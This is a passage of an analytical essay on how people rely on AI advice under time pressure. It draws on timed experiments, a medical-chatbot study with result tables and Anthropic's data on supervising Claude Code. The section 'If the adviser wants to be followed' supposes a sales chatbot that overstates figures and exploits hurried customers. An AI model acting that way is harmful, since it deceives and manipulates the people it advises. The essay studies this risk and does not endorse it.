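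More time to think does not solve the problem by itself. Rastogi and colleagues gave people longer on the cases where the AI reported low confidence and less on the others. This helped people reject low-confidence advice that was wrong, but their overall performance was roughly the same as under other ways of dividing the time.

Some of what these studies count as over-reliance may also be sensible. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants classify as many distorted images as they can within a time limit. For each image, they can accept the AI's label or go to another screen and choose among 16 labels themselves. Accepting labels that are probably right leaves more time for the difficult images, though some of those labels will be wrong. We can't call accepting a wrong label a mistake without knowing what the person did with the time saved.

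### If the adviser wants to be followed

None of the advisers in these timed experiments gained anything from being followed. The AI that treated aliens made mistakes at random, whereas a chatbot tuned to sell strawberries would always err in the same direction. A calculation with the pathologists' figures shows why this difference matters.

Suppose the grocer's own estimate is unbiased and typically misses by 20 crates. The chatbot tells her a number that is exactly b too high, as the language models in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues usually did, and she doesn't know about the bias. If she moves a fraction w of the way from her estimate to the chatbot's, her expected loss is

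(1 − w)² × 0.2² + w²b²

With a bias of 10 crates, raising w from 0.48 to 0.54 reduces her typical miss from 11.5 crates to 10.7. Hurry helps her in this case because she was giving the chatbot too little weight. With a bias of 30 crates, the same change increases her typical miss from 17.8 crates to 18.6. The extra reliance becomes harmful once the bias exceeds about 20 crates. We therefore can't learn from experiments with impartial advisers whether a hurried person's greater reliance is dangerous.

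The chatbot could also adapt to her. If its designers knew that hurried customers move halfway to its number, they could have it overstate sales by 20 crates to sell 10 extra. An experiment to measure this would have to pay the adviser for influencing the decision and tell it how much time the person had.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), some participants saw only an AI's prediction, while others also read an explanation, which in some cases was written to persuade. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, but mostly when its prediction was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. People also responded much more slowly with the most persuasive version, even though response time was counted only from when the full explanation had appeared. A grocer with two minutes left to place an order would use some of that time on an explanation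 that didn't improve her decision.

Advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In the fourth study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 853 participants, people withheld judgement far less often when AI advice appeared automatically. Paying them for accuracy made them withhold judgement only modestly more often, with or without advice. Payment also made those with advice more likely to override it, which improved their accuracy.

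These participants had no deadline, but the finding matters for urgent decisions because someone who admits she doesn't know can still choose a cautious option or call somebody else. A grocer who orders 80 crates because a chatbot gave that number may never consider a small first order.

### Conversations about medical symptoms

In the timed experiments, the AI already has the facts of the case, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache has to supply them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten cases, including one about a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves as the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance,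 and named the conditions they had in mind.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. Those with a model could send it as many messages as they liked, and those in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the cases and had it answer the same questions alone.

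| Model | Names a relevant condition, given the full case | Names one in conversation with a participant | Chooses the right course of action, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | 49% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | 56% |

The participants who talked to these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, which was no better than the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

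Given the full case, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. In conversation with participants they did so about 69 per cent of the time, and the participants' final answers included one less than 35 per cent of the time. Roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model made its suggestions, and at least 34 more between the suggestions and the final answer. The second figure is approximate, because some participants may have thought of a relevant condition that the model never mentioned.

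The information participants left out when consulting the model was mostly symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the opening message omitted part of what the model needed. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Several participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

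Participants had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of them were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In the full set of conversations, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

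These results seem to contradict the timed experiments, where people followed bad advice too readily, but the form of the advice may explain the difference. The AI in those experiments gave one clear recommendation, while the medical chatbots usually offered several possibilities to people who lacked the knowledge to choose between them. A person with little time may be more likely to use a single recommendation, whether it is right or wrong.

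The models did best when they had the whole case at once, and the tests of instructions given in pieces also favor putting everything into one message. But the doctors who wrote the cases knew which details mattered, and a patient often doesn't. A user in a hurry who has to guess what is relevant may need the model to ask questions, even though each one uses up a round.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, much better than real people but far below the 95 per cent achieved when the full case was given in a single message. They chose the right course of action in 57 per cent of cases. Much of the loss therefore occurs even when the patient has no trouble reading or writing. The simulated results also predicted poorly which cases real people would find hard,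 so a developer can't rely on them to judge whether a chatbot is safe in an emergency.

The models date from 2024. Newer ones might ask better questions or give clearer answers, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would produce better results with real users. They also note that people reading about an invented illness don't feel the urgency of a real one. The participants had no deadline, and the paper doesn't report how long their conversations took, so we can't estimate the benefit of each minute of conversation. The models also had no stake in the participants' choices, so the experiment doesn't show how people would fare with a chatbot that earned money by referring them to a private clinic.

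### How people supervise AI agents at work

Records of real use are messier than experimental data, but the people in them have a reason to care about the result. The most detailed records concern agents, AI systems that use software tools to act as well as give advice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

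Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Most users can therefore correct the agent often, but a few let it work for longer than the grocer's entire conversation with the representative.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they check fewer actions in advance but step in more often. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. The figures fit that interpretation, although experienced users may also take on harder tasks,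 where more goes wrong.

On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table gives the most common reasons for both kinds of stop, from a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Claude itself sorted them into categories, so the percentages are only as reliable as its judgement.

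| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
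| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

In about a third of the interruptions, users supply something the agent lacked, the kind of information that the medical participants often failed to pass on. Another 17 per cent come from users who didn't want to wait or thought the agent was doing too much. That is the closest these records come to measuring the harm from delay. The records don't show whether the interruption improved the result, or whether the agent asked at the right moment.

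What the agent asks also affects how carefully people answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests for a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve them without thinking. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Still, the contrast suggests that someone with little time should spend it reviewing the whole plan once rather than each action separately.

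Programmers can usually undo a mistake, so evidence about them is a poor guide to emergencies. Across the wider range of agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. Records from emergency departments or network security teams would be more useful if they included the time of each question to an AI system, the time of the decision and the eventual outcome. With enough such records, we could estimate how much a second question improves a decision and compare that with the harm caused by waiting.
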